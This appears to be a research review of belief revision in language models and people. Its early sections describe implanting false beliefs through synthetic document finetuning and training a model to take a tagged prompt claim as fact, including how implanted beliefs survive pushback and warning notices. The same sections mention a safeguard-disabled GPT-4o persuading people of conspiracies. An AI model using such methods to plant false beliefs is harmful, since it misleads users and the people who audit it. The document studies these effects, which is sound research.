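Under Newton's law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational force to a quarter. Under an inverse-cube law, it would fall to an eighth. After training on documents that attributed the inverse-cube law to Newton, the model used that law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But the model could identify the inverse-cube law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

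The request for criticism might itself suggest that there is an error to find. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same request usually failed to expose the more plausible implanted claims.

In AGM theory, the Levi identity requires removing the old law before adding the new one. Training seems to have added the new law without removing the old one. The result resembles an inconsistent belief base that contains both laws, and the model uses one or the other depending on the question. For the more plausible claims, the ordinary probe classified the original belief as false, which looks more like a completed revision.

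The document-trained models also defended their new beliefs. When the researchers pointed out facts that contradicted an implanted claim, the models often replied that the matter needed a "nuanced understanding" and continued to accept both the claim and the facts. This loosely resembles how Le Verrier defended Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, Neptune, except that the models' reply makes no prediction that anyone could check.

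Detailed contrary text was much more effective than argument. In one test, the model appeared to run a web search that returned a full description of the truth, and its belief in the implanted claim fell substantially. When the same kind of search returned the false description to a model with no special training, that model's beliefs shifted towards the falsehood by a similar amount for most types of claim. An authoritative-looking source therefore changed implanted and original beliefs about equally.

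### Training a model to take its prompt as fact

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new round of training for every set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe whatever claim appeared inside a special tag in its system prompt. They wrote documents about false claims, put the matching claim in the tag before each document, and trained the model to predict the document. They trained their main model, based on Qwen3-8B, on 1,025 claims with roughly 500 documents each. They then tested whether the method generalized by putting new claims in the tag.

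A prompted model may simply be following instructions, so Sutradhar and Roger counted a response as belief only if it acted on the claim and never named the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning. On simple questions about unseen claims, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%.

They then tested whether the beliefs survived pushback. The user first asked the model what it knew about the claim and whether the claim was accurate. The user then asked whether the model was sure, since reliable sources contradicted the claim. Finally, the user reported having checked authoritative references that stated the opposite, and told the model to correct itself. A belief counted as surviving only if the model asserted it at the start and after both objections. In one transcript, the model had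 been given the claim that Netflix was founded in 1998, a year after the actual date, and it insisted throughout that this was accurate.

The specially trained model withstood pushback better than the original model given the same prompt, but not as well as models trained on documents about the one claim. Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt. This made its beliefs more resistant to pushback, though still less so than those of the document-trained models.

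Egregious claims and claims about recent events held up worst. The result for recent events is striking because those claims were the easiest to implant with synthetic documents. To explain similar results on other tests, Sutradhar and Roger say that the model knows nothing else about such an event, so it attributes the claim to the prompt. If so, egregious claims may fail because they contradict much of the model's earlier training, and claims about recent events may fail because only the tag supports them.

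The demanding measure is needed because a model can act on a claim while only supposing it to be true. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the claims. It was mostly reasoning from a supposition, since it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

The researchers also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they point towards. When the original model handled a false claim, words like "false" and "incorrect" appeared more often than usual. In the specially trained Qwen3-8B, they appeared no more often for false claims than for true ones. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't just pretending to believe the claims, but it may have learned to stop flagging anything in the tag. Sutradhar and Roger are wary of their behavioural scores after reinforcement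 learning, because the reward was nearly identical to the measure of belief.

### How far a change spreads

Changing one belief should also change related beliefs. Someone who learns that Arthur Green studied law rather than architecture should think it less likely that he is an architect. Researchers who edit models call these consequences ripple effects. These effects are hard to check with real facts because nobody can say exactly how much the related probabilities should change.

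In 2024, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which the right answer could be calculated. They took people, places and other entities from the database Wikidata and defined links between their properties, such as from place of education to occupation. From these they generated a corpus of simple sentences totalling 204 million tokens. They included some noise, so the corpus sometimes gave different schools for the same person. They trained an 83-million-parameter language model from scratch on this corpus, and it memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 facts.

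Their standard of comparison was a Bayesian reasoner that had read the same sentences. If the corpus contains N sentences about where Green studied, c of them name a particular school, and there are K possible schools, then

P(that school) = (c + 1) / (N + K).

With K = 2, this is the rule for predicting coin tosses. The reasoner's credence that Green is an architect is then an average over the schools:

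P(architect) = Σ P(architect | school) × P(school).

Suppose it is 90% sure that Green went to an architecture school, where 70% of students become architects, and gives the remaining 10% to a law school, where 2% do. Its credence that he is an architect is 0.63 + 0.002, or about 0.63. If an edit raises the credence in the law school to 0.95, the credence that he is an architect should drop to 0.035 + 0.019, or about 0.05. (These figures are invented.)

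The Bayesian reasoner treated the edit as either 1,000 new observations or just enough to make the new fact 95% probable. The language model was briefly finetuned on the sentence itself. The table compares the language model's answers and probabilities with the Bayesian reasoner's, before and after the edits. The last two columns cover only edits that should have changed the answer to the related question.

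| Measure | All edits, before | All edits, after | Related answer should change, before | Related answer should change, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Right answer, related fact | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| Average error in probability, edited fact | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Average error in probability, related fact | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

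The edits did what the researchers had trained for and almost nothing else. Green's new school implied a new occupation, but the model gave the right occupation only 1% of the time. It did not even reliably accept the edited sentence when the words "is true" followed it. Its answers about other people hardly changed, which was the correct result.

However, the model was already poor at Bayesian reasoning before editing. Its probabilities for related facts were off by 0.34 on average in the cases that mattered most, and it had never learned what "not" and "or" mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. They also tested only one editing method, which trained the model on one bare sentence at a time.

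Later work with larger models and richer training found that implanted false beliefs spread much further. The variety of the documents seems to matter most. Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed only how varied they were. Paraphrases of a single description did about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the claim, but much worse when the model had to apply it in distant tasks. After training on English documents, the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

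Some of this spread may have been taught directly, because the descriptions behind the documents included consequences of the claim. A model could have read about hotter ovens and their effects instead of working them out. Sutradhar and Roger's experiment avoids this problem because their model had never seen a document about the claims in the test. It still reasoned from most of them nearly as often as models trained on the specific claim, whether asked about consequences or for rough estimates. Claims about recent events were again the exception. The method also worked on edits from RippleEdits, a public collection of altered facts for testing ripple effects, though less well until the researchers added reinforcement learning.

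Many of those questions required only a short step. Given the claim that Apple was founded in 1995, the model subtracted 1995 from 2023 and concluded that the company was 28 years old. The claim was also in the prompt, and the model could write out its reasoning. Hase and colleagues gave their model a harder task, because it had to give the new occupation immediately, from altered weights.

These newer tests check the direction of a change but not its size. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* defines a downstream belief of an implanted claim R as any B for which P(B) < P(B | R) < 1. The test also includes the negation of each downstream belief, which can reveal whether a model has only become more likely to agree with statements in general. A researcher needs something like the artificial world of 2024 to say how much the probability of B should rise.

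Training a model on a false claim can also change its unrelated beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various entities, including Hogwarts and an invented river, were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at distinguishing real entities from fictional ones, while the model trained to believe its tag kept most of this ability. A claim about film stock or interest rates is not evidence about whether Hogwarts exists, so a Bayesian who learned such a claim would not have changed that belief.

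### Whether training documents are evidence

Further experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that the effect of training documents on a model mostly doesn't depend on who wrote them or whether they repeat earlier ones. A person reading a report can ask about both, and the effect on a model should depend on both if the documents work as evidence for it.

The researchers varied whether the documents cited well-known real institutions, invented ones or none, and found no difference in belief. They also put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief only in the egregious claims, even though the model could recognise it when asked whether such a document was trustworthy. Training the model beforehand on accounts of synthetic document finetuning made no difference.

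Repeating documents also worked. The researchers trained models for the same number of steps on far fewer documents, so the models saw each one many times. For the more plausible claims, this was about as effective as using 40,000 different documents, even though a Bayesian would learn nothing from rereading the same document. But for one egregious claim, about a supposed habit among programmers, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the number of different documents dropped to 2,000.

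Training therefore looks most like persuasion when the claims are egregious. These claims needed more documents, repetition was a poorer substitute for variety, and warnings had some effect. But a mechanical explanation would also fit. Pretraining has shaped the weights with a vast amount of text that contradicts these claims, and a small amount of training on documents that assert them may not be enough to undo it.

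One kind of framing did block belief completely. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which its instructions said the claims were false and told it to pretend they were true. When they removed those instructions, the model stopped asserting the claims. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. If so, the result depended on which part of the model the training changed, not on any judgement about the documents.

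Hase and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect something like this. Pretraining never requires a model to take in new information and adjust its other beliefs, so a few more steps of the same kind of training have no obvious connection to rational revision. They also mention a contrary finding, that models in finetuning sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative. A typical edit comes without a source or context, so a model can't do this.

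If training mainly causes a model's beliefs rather than giving it evidence for them, a belief's resistance to retraining does not measure how much evidence supports it. The false claims typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. These figures do not measure the evidence behind the old beliefs, because copies of a single document can have much of the same effect, and copies add no evidence.

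Resistance within a conversation is different because the model has a text to assess. If a model is confident that cakes bake at 450°F and is told only that this is wrong, it may be right to keep its belief, given its existing credences. The same defence applies to a model that refuses to give up 350°F. Pretraining installed the belief in 350°F in much the same way as the documents installed the belief in 450°F. The 350°F belief is better because most of the text behind it was written by people who had reason to get the temperature right.

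## When the support for a belief is withdrawn

Suppose a baker learned from a magazine that cakes bake at 350°F, then finds out that the magazine invented its recipes. The discovery removes the baker's reason for the belief but, unlike a batch of raw cakes, it isn't evidence that the temperature is wrong.

Bayes' rule distinguishes losing evidence for a belief from gaining evidence against it. Suppose two independent witnesses, each right 80% of the time, report that a light was on. Starting from even odds, each report multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds become 16 to 1, a credence of 0.94. If the second witness turns out to have been in another town and made the story up, that report no longer counts, and the credence falls to 0.80. If the second witness had instead honestly reported that the light was off, the credence would be 0.50. A reasoner who loses a reason should return to the credence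 that the remaining evidence supports, which may still be high enough to keep the belief.

### Keeping track of reasons

Programmers faced this problem before AGM theory existed. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with its justifications. A justification lists other beliefs that the program must hold, and sometimes beliefs that it must not hold. The justification for "Tweety flies", for example, might require the program to hold "Tweety is a bird" and not hold "Tweety is a penguin". The program keeps a belief as long as at least one of its justifications is satisfied and does not depend, directly or indirectly, on the belief itself. When it drops a belief, it checks every other belief that relied on it and drops those left without such a justification.

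Suppose Bob expects Ms Smith to vote for a steel subsidy because he has read that her party supports it. He has also read that she promised the steelworkers her vote. If the report about the party turns out to be mistaken, a truth maintenance system would keep the belief because of the promise. If the promise also turns out to be a forgery, the system would drop the belief without concluding that she won't vote for the subsidy. Almeida and Casals note that the designers of these early systems paid close attention to practical limits on computing, which later theorists often treated as secondary.

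According to the foundations theory, the philosophical view behind this design, a belief is justified only while the reasoner has adequate reasons for it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued against this view in *Change in View* (1986). He pointed out that people rarely remember why they came to believe something, and that recording every reason would clutter their minds. Someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain usually can't say where they learned it. If people had to give up every belief whose grounds they had forgotten, they would have few beliefs left. Harman defended a coherence theory, on which people may keep a belief until they have a particular reason to doubt it, such as learning that their grounds for it were no good.

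The theories therefore disagree about a belief whose origin the reasoner has forgotten, but under both, the reasoner should give up a belief it knows to rest entirely on a discredited source. A language model can be in either position. It usually has no record of where it learned something in training, but it can consult evidence in a prompt again.

### People who learn that their evidence was false

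In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) tested the case on which the theories agree. They ran two experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received false feedback that they had done well or badly. The experimenters then explained that they had assigned the feedback at random beforehand. The participants accepted this, but their ratings of their own ability still leaned towards the false feedback. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

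In the second experiment, observers watched the task and overheard the debriefing. They kept their first impressions of the participants too, so flattered or wounded pride can't be the whole explanation. A longer debriefing, which also described perseverance and how it works, generally removed the participants' mistaken views of themselves.

The belief probably persists in part because people look for explanations of the feedback. A student who is told that she did well may remember occasions when she correctly guessed a friend's mood. Those memories are real, and the debriefing does not discredit them. In Doyle's terms, her belief now has a second justification. But the false feedback directed her search, and she would have found different memories if she had been told that she did badly. The longer debriefing may work because it shows people that their remaining reasons also came from the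 feedback.

A second line of research uses news stories instead of personal feedback. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual design, in which people read 10 to 15 short statements about an event. In one well-known story, by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, a warehouse burns down. An early statement implies that someone had stored flammable materials carelessly, and a later one corrects it. Readers then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Many show the continued-influence effect, meaning that they still rely on the flammable materials in their answers even when they remember the correction.

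The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* notes that readers who see a correction typically rely on the false cause less than readers who see no correction, but often more than readers who never saw the false cause.

Some continued influence might be reasonable. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a story in which a waterworks shuts down because a company supposedly dumped toxic chemicals. Readers later learn that there was no evidence against the company and that it had complied with all standards. A reader who thinks companies often hide such things could rationally stay a little suspicious. The correction also leaves the dead fish in the story unexplained, and people resolving a contradiction like to have an explanation, as the story of the viper bite showed.

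Later studies have found limits to the effect. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, the false claim had less influence when the correction explicitly reminded readers of it. *Did he or didn't he?* tested whether a retracted accusation still affects people's impressions of the person accused. One of its three experiments found a small effect, the other two found none, and the pooled results were inconclusive.

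In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards disabled argued for a conspiracy theory with some of the 1,092 participants and increased their belief in it. A corrective debriefing then lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to below its level before the conversation. Ending up below that level would be an overreaction if the debriefing only withdrew the chatbot's arguments, but justified if it also gave people reasons to reject the theory.

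### From adding premises to removing them

The first large test of this kind on language models weakened the support for a conclusion by adding a premise, not by withdrawing one. In *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called Belief-R from a task that Ruth Byrne had given to people in 1989. A typical item gives two premises: if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and she has an essay to finish. The model should conclude that she will study late. A third premise then says either that she will study late if the library stays open, or that she will study late if she has textbooks to read. The library premise suggests that the library might close, so the expected answer becomes "she may or may not". The conclusion should stay the same after the textbook premise, which only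 adds another reason to study.

The researchers tested about 30 models on roughly 1,700 such items. Most of the smaller models almost never changed their answers when they should have. Larger models did better, but those that were good at this also tended to change answers they should have kept. The best scored about 50% when accuracy was averaged across the two kinds of item, the same as a model that always kept its answer would score. Asking the models to reason step by step hardly helped.

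These results are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. The question was what "necessarily" follows if the premises are true. In classical logic, an extra premise can't invalidate an argument, so the conclusion that she will study late follows in both versions. The expected answers came from human annotators, who treated the library being open as an unstated requirement. Some models that failed to revise may have been answering the question as worded.

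Two later benchmarks do remove premises. In Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona's *ReviseQA* (2025), each turn of a conversation adds or removes facts and rules, and models often failed to keep their conclusions consistent with the updated set. Dhanda's *DeltaLogic* (2026) makes a single edit to a logic problem and asks the same question again. Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, kept their old answers on 60% of the problems that they had first answered correctly and where the edit changed the correct answer. On problems from one source, Qwen3-4B never gave the right answer after an edit removed the support for the original one. An even smaller model got these problems right, but only because it answered "uncertain" to everything after an edit. These figures are rough because each model was tested on only 20 or 30 problems.

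Neither benchmark includes a case in which a conclusion loses one support but is still justified by another. Removing support always changes the right answer, so a model can succeed by changing its answer whenever support is withdrawn.

### When another reason remains

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) filled this gap by testing both outcomes in ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, was told to withdraw part of the evidence, and answered again with the whole conversation still in context.

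In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one item, A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement "B has priority". The answer is still B, because B also has the highest score. In the matching item, A and B swap scores, so the withdrawal should change the answer from B to A.

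The researchers adapted three existing datasets in the same way. In bAbI, the model uses reports of people's movements to track where they are. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a statement follows from a set of premises. For example, the premises might be that blue people are quiet, that kind people are quiet, and that Anne is both blue and kind. If the user then withdraws "Anne is blue", it still follows that Anne is quiet, because she is kind. The table gives average accuracy across the ten models.

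| Task | First answer | Should stay, direct answer | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, direct answer | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The 93.1% does not show that models revise well when they need to. A model would get every "change" item right and every "stay" item wrong if it wrongly removed the candidate along with the priority, then chose the better of the other two. OLMo-3-7B came very close to this pattern, scoring 98.9% on "change" items and 0.2% on "stay" items. Some written explanations contain the same mistake. In one item, two Gemma models chose candidate X for having "the highest score at 774", although S, who had just lost priority,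 had 837. These models seem to have misunderstood what was being withdrawn, which is a narrower fault than being unable to revise a belief.

Accuracy on the "stay" items also varied widely between models, from 0.2% to 97.8%, with an average of 46.7%. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, scored highest, but Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.1%, so size is not the only factor. None of the ten models is close to the strongest available in late 2026, so the average is weak evidence of how those would perform.

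On FOLIO, models often gave up a conclusion after a premise was withdrawn, and in the example Park and colleagues give, the premise was irrelevant to the conclusion. Whenever the right answer changed, it changed to "unknown", so a model that answered "unknown" after every withdrawal would get the same lopsided scores. The models' first answers were also wrong more than a third of the time, and a model that had wrongly answered "unknown" from the start would still get credit on the items where the answer should change.

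The pattern reversed on bAbI. If a story says Mary went to the kitchen and then the garden, withdrawing the report about the garden should change the answer back to the kitchen. Models got such changes right 56.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% when the answer should have stayed the same. Some of the errors may have been answers of "unknown" rather than repeats of the old answer, since the instructions allowed that reply.

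On ProofWriter, some models treated losing a reason for a claim as evidence against it. On one item, Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement could no longer be derived, then answered "false" instead of "unknown". Doyle's program cannot make this mistake because it stores a belief and its negation as separate entries, each needing its own justification.

ProofWriter also helps to reconcile these results with Dhanda's. Park and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, one of the models that kept its original answers too often in *DeltaLogic*. When it needed to change its answer, it gave the right one 91% of the time on FOLIO but only 15% of the time on ProofWriter, the source of all of Dhanda's removal problems. Whether a model seems to keep its answers too long or abandon them too soon may depend as much on the type of problem as on the model.

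### What helps models reassess

Most models did better when they wrote a short explanation before answering. This raised average accuracy on the "stay" items by 13 to 28 percentage points, depending on the task. On the candidate task, Qwen3-4B rose from 29% to 95%, but Mistral-7B rose only from 5% to 9%. Gemma3-4B got better at keeping its answer but worse at changing it.

Telling models what to do made much less difference. In five of the models, an instruction to judge from the remaining evidence raised direct accuracy on the "stay" items by an average of 3.2 points, and general advice to answer carefully raised it by 1.4 points. These gains are uncertain because the scores without instructions came from a separate run.

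Training worked far better. Park and colleagues finetuned the same five models on 500 to 1,000 examples from one task at a time, without written reasoning. Accuracy on that task's "stay" items rose by an average of 32 to 53 points, and every model scored nearly 99% or higher on the candidate task. But training on the candidate task improved accuracy on the "stay" items in the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points, so most of what the models learned was probably specific to the task.

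*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer from a different kind of training. Models had to list every rule that fitted a series of examples. Sometimes the user corrected an earlier example, which could bring back rules that the original example had excluded. On 60% of these problems, Qwen3.5-9B made a mistake after the correction in at least one of three attempts, and a prompt explaining how to keep track of the evidence did not help. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate lists cut the figure to 8%. The same training also cut failures after corrections from 63% to 21% on an unrelated task, diagnosing faulty circuits. Practice at listing every remaining possibility may teach a more general skill than practice at choosing one.

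### Keeping too much and dropping too much

These studies seem to show that people kept beliefs that had lost their support, while models gave up answers that still had some, but most of the human experiments could detect only the first error. The debriefing was supposed to remove all support for the students' impressions of their ability, and the correction was supposed to do the same for the story about flammable materials. An experiment can show whether people also give up too much only if some support remains, as in the candidate task. People did give up too much in the experiments on causal stories, where readers who learned that David had not put the book on the shelf also stopped believing that the shelf had collapsed.

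Models make the first error too. *Lost with a Map* (2026) found that a statement the user had replaced still influenced open-weight models several turns later, though much less than at first. *DERELAB* (2026) reports that, when reasoning from rules with exceptions, nearly all the models it tested accepted evidence for a conclusion more readily than evidence against it. *AGM-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on 2,400 artificial problems and found that, after repeated revisions, they made both errors, retaining retracted information and dropping beliefs that the new information did not affect.

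The beliefs also differ in kind. A student's view of her own sensitivity connects to years of memories, any of which can still support it after the test score is withdrawn. A model's choice of candidate B rests on two lines of text that it read a moment earlier. The model has not drawn further conclusions from that choice, so its readiness to abandon B is weak evidence about how it would treat an assumption that it relies on throughout a long piece of work. A closer comparison would give people the candidate task and have models use a false report to explain several other facts before revealing that the report was invented.

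## The noisy Bayesian agent

Experiments on entrenchment compare what a reasoner reports before and after seeing evidence. If the reports hardly change, the reasoner may have held on to its belief. But the same reports could come from a noisy Bayesian agent, whose underlying credences follow Bayes' rule exactly while its stated judgements contain random error. If b is the agent's credence, the experimenter records

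r = f(b) + e,

where f(b) is the agent's average report for that credence, and e is an error that averages zero and is new each time. In the simplest case f(b) is just b. In the models that psychologists have proposed for people, f pulls reports towards 0.5, and this can look like stubbornness.

### People and poker chips

These models grew out of experiments with bags of poker chips. One bag might hold 70% red chips and 30% black, and another the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws some chips and asks how likely they are to have come from the mostly red bag. Each red chip should multiply the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and each black chip should divide them by the same amount. After eight red chips and four black ones, the odds should be about 30 to 1, which is a credence of 0.97.

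People revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call conservatism. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, estimated that people need roughly two to five observations to revise their beliefs as much as one observation warrants. At that rate, the twelve chips would raise people's probability estimates only to between 0.66 and 0.84. Edwards thought people understood what each chip meant but could not properly combine the evidence from several chips.

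Conservatism still appears in newer tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI assistant on grammar, travel plans and questions about images. They updated their estimates of its accuracy at about half the Bayesian rate.

The bias depends on the strength of the evidence, however. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, had already found that people were less conservative when each observation was less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, went on to test much weaker evidence. They point out that a survey of over 500 earlier experimental conditions included none in which a signal was right less than 60% of the time. In their simplest condition, 500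 people started at even odds and saw one signal, at 16 different strengths. If S is the logarithm of the odds that the signal is right, people responded on average as if its strength were

0.88 × S^0.76.

By this formula, a signal that is right 90% of the time raises people's belief only to about 83%, while one that is right 51% of the time has nearly twice the effect it should. People switch from overreacting to underreacting when the signal is right 64% of the time. Since these people saw only one signal, difficulty combining evidence can't fully explain conservatism.

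Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people are unsure how strong a signal is, so they treat it as closer to typical strength than it is. In support of this, people whose perception of the signals varied more overreacted more to weak signals and underreacted more to strong ones. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, combine this imprecise processing with limited attention and predict overreaction in complex environments.

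### Misread memories

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, trace several biases to errors in recall. In their model, someone who is asked how likely rain is looks through remembered days and counts the rainy ones. Each day has a small probability d of being misread, so that a rainy day counts as dry or a dry day as rainy. If the true proportion of rainy days is p, the average report is

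(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d.

With d = 0.1, an agent with a credence of 0.2 reports 0.26 on average, and one with a credence of 0.8 reports 0.74. An agent that correctly moves from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore seems to move from 0.26 to 0.74, a fifth less than it should, even though none of its beliefs are entrenched.

The illusion is stronger for beliefs that the agent is very sure of. Suppose contrary evidence lowers a credence from 0.99 to 0.90, which divides the odds by 11. The average report falls from 0.892 to 0.82, which divides the odds by only 1.8. A researcher who took the reports as the agent's true credences would conclude that the agent had largely ignored the evidence.

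Researchers can test the model without knowing anyone's true credences, because the errors cancel in some sums but not in others. The table uses invented credences and d = 0.1.

| Event | Credence | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Rainy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cold and rainy | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Cold or rainy | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Rainy and not cold | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Probability theory requires that P(cold) + P(rainy) − P(cold and rainy) − P(cold or rainy) = 0. The reports satisfy this, since 0.42 + 0.50 − 0.26 − 0.66 = 0. Each report contains one d, and the d's cancel because two reports are added and two are subtracted. Probability theory also requires that P(cold) + P(rainy and not cold) − P(cold or rainy) = 0, but the reports give 0.42 + 0.34 − 0.66 = 0.10, which is d, because two reports are added and only one is subtracted. Sums with two more positive terms than negative ones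 leave 2d.

Costello and Watts first checked this with 83 people who had estimated the chances of various kinds of weather in Ireland. The four-term sum averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 100, very close to zero. Yet the same people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases, rating "A and B" as more probable than A or B alone. In the model, this happens when random errors push the estimate for the conjunction above the estimate for one of its parts.

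In a second experiment, with 66 students, the four-term sum averaged −3.90, and another sum that should also have cancelled averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts pool the two to get −0.01, but that figure is near zero only because the two averages have opposite signs. Each average is over three standard errors from zero if we treat the 594 values behind it as independent, though values from the same student probably aren't. A later version of the model allows more noise for compound events such as "cold and rainy", which can account for small departures from zero.

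The predictions were more accurate for the sums that should leave d or 2d. The four sums predicted to equal d had similar averages, and the two predicted to equal 2d averaged about twice that. Students with a higher estimated d also committed the conjunction fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57. Part of that correlation comes from how d is estimated, because one of the sums used, P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A), is larger for anyone who rates "A and B" highly compared with A.

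The original model also can't explain a conjunction fallacy rate above 50%, because the average reported probability of a conjunction never exceeds the average for either part. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, over 80% of people thought that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Costello and Watts reply that the wording inflated this figure, and that better-controlled experiments generally find rates of about 50% or lower.

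### From estimates to updates

None of this shows that people follow Bayes' rule, as Costello and Watts acknowledge. Someone could estimate the chance of rain from noisy memories and still revise the estimate badly after seeing dark clouds. *Probability Theory Plus Noise* (Costello and Watts, 2018) therefore extended the model to the poker chips. A person imagines samples from each bag and miscounts each chip with probability d, so a bag with a proportion p of red chips seems to have (1 − 2d)p + d. With d = 0.1, 70% becomes 66%, and each red chip multiplies the odds by 1.94 instead of 2.33. After eight red chips and four black ones, the average answer is at most 0.93, compared with the correct 0.97.

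That is conservative, but much less so than Edwards's subjects were. In this calculation, d would have to be about 0.24 for two chips to shift the estimate as much as one should, and about 0.39 for five chips to do so. Costello and Watts used 0.25 in their 2014 simulations and 0.1 in their 2018 ones, so their values comfortably fit only the milder end of Edwards's range.

Overreaction to weak evidence is a bigger problem for the model. If the bags are 55% and 45% red, miscounting makes them seem 54% and 46% red, so each chip still has too little effect. Pulling the final report towards 0.5 reduces the effect further. This kind of noise can't produce the overreaction that Augenblick and colleagues found. Their account explains it because people who are unsure how strong a signal is perceive its strength as closer to a typical value, which is higher than the true strength of a very weak signal.

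People give unbiased estimates in some tasks. In an experiment by Charles Gallistel and colleagues, participants drew coloured circles from a box and kept a running estimate of the proportion of one colour. The true proportion sometimes changed without warning. Participants' median estimates matched the true proportions across the whole range. Costello and Watts explain this as two effects of noise cancelling each other out. Miscounting the observed circles pulls the estimate towards 0.5, while miscounting the imagined samples used to check the estimate pushes it away from 0.5. In their simulations, the bias disappeared when both error rates were 0.1 and returned when either was set to zero. The explanation relies on the two rates being similar, but the experiment shows that compression measured in one task may not apply in another.

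### A few samples and a prior

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same compression without any misreading. In their model, a person recalls or imagines N instances and then allows for the smallness of the sample by combining it with a prior. The prior has the effect of adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures. The average report is

(Np + β) / (N + 2β).

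With β = 1, this is the earlier rule for predicting coin tosses, applied to samples drawn from the mind. Someone who remembers throwing one ball at a coconut and hitting it would estimate the chance of another hit as 2/3 instead of 1. The adjustment makes estimates from small samples more accurate on average but introduces some incoherence between them.

For eight samples and β = 1, the formula becomes 0.8p + 0.1, exactly the average report of someone who misreads a tenth of their memories. In general, the two models give the same averages for simple events when

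d = β / (N + 2β).

A move from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore again appears as a move from 0.26 to 0.74. Here, though, the compression is a sensible response to having few samples, and it shrinks if the person draws more.

The models differ in how they handle conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given that it is icy. In Costello and Watts's model, people divide one noisy count by another, whereas the sampler estimates a conditional probability like any other and pulls it towards 0.5. As a result, some identities involving conditional probabilities should hold on average in Costello and Watts's model but fail in the sampler when two events are closely linked.

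Zhu and colleagues tested four such identities with 59 people and two pairs of closely linked descriptions, "icy"/"frosty" and "normal"/"typical". Seven of the eight results departed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler best described the average answers of 40 people, while the account based on misread memories best described those of 18. With 84 people and only loosely related pairs, such as "cold"/"rainy", the identities were close to zero, and the sampler best described the average answers of 52 people.

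When Zhu and colleagues fitted individual answers instead of averages, the sampler did better only if they assumed that people draw few samples. In the experiment with loosely related pairs, the misreading model did better once they allowed 24 samples or more, though people's habit of rounding their answers may have affected this comparison. That experiment also included a closely linked pair, "warm" and "snowy", which could have provided another test of the identities, but the researchers left it out of the analysis.

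Further evidence comes from how much people's answers vary when they judge the same event repeatedly. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) describes earlier findings that these answers vary most near 0.5 and least near 0 and 1. The 2014 version of the misreading model has people count every relevant memory, which implies the same variation at every probability. The sampler and the 2018 version have people draw a limited sample of memories, which produces more variation near 0.5.

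### The martingale property

Bayes' rule also restricts how an agent can expect its own credences to change. Consider all the evidence E that an agent might see next, and weight each resulting credence in H by how probable the agent thinks that evidence is:

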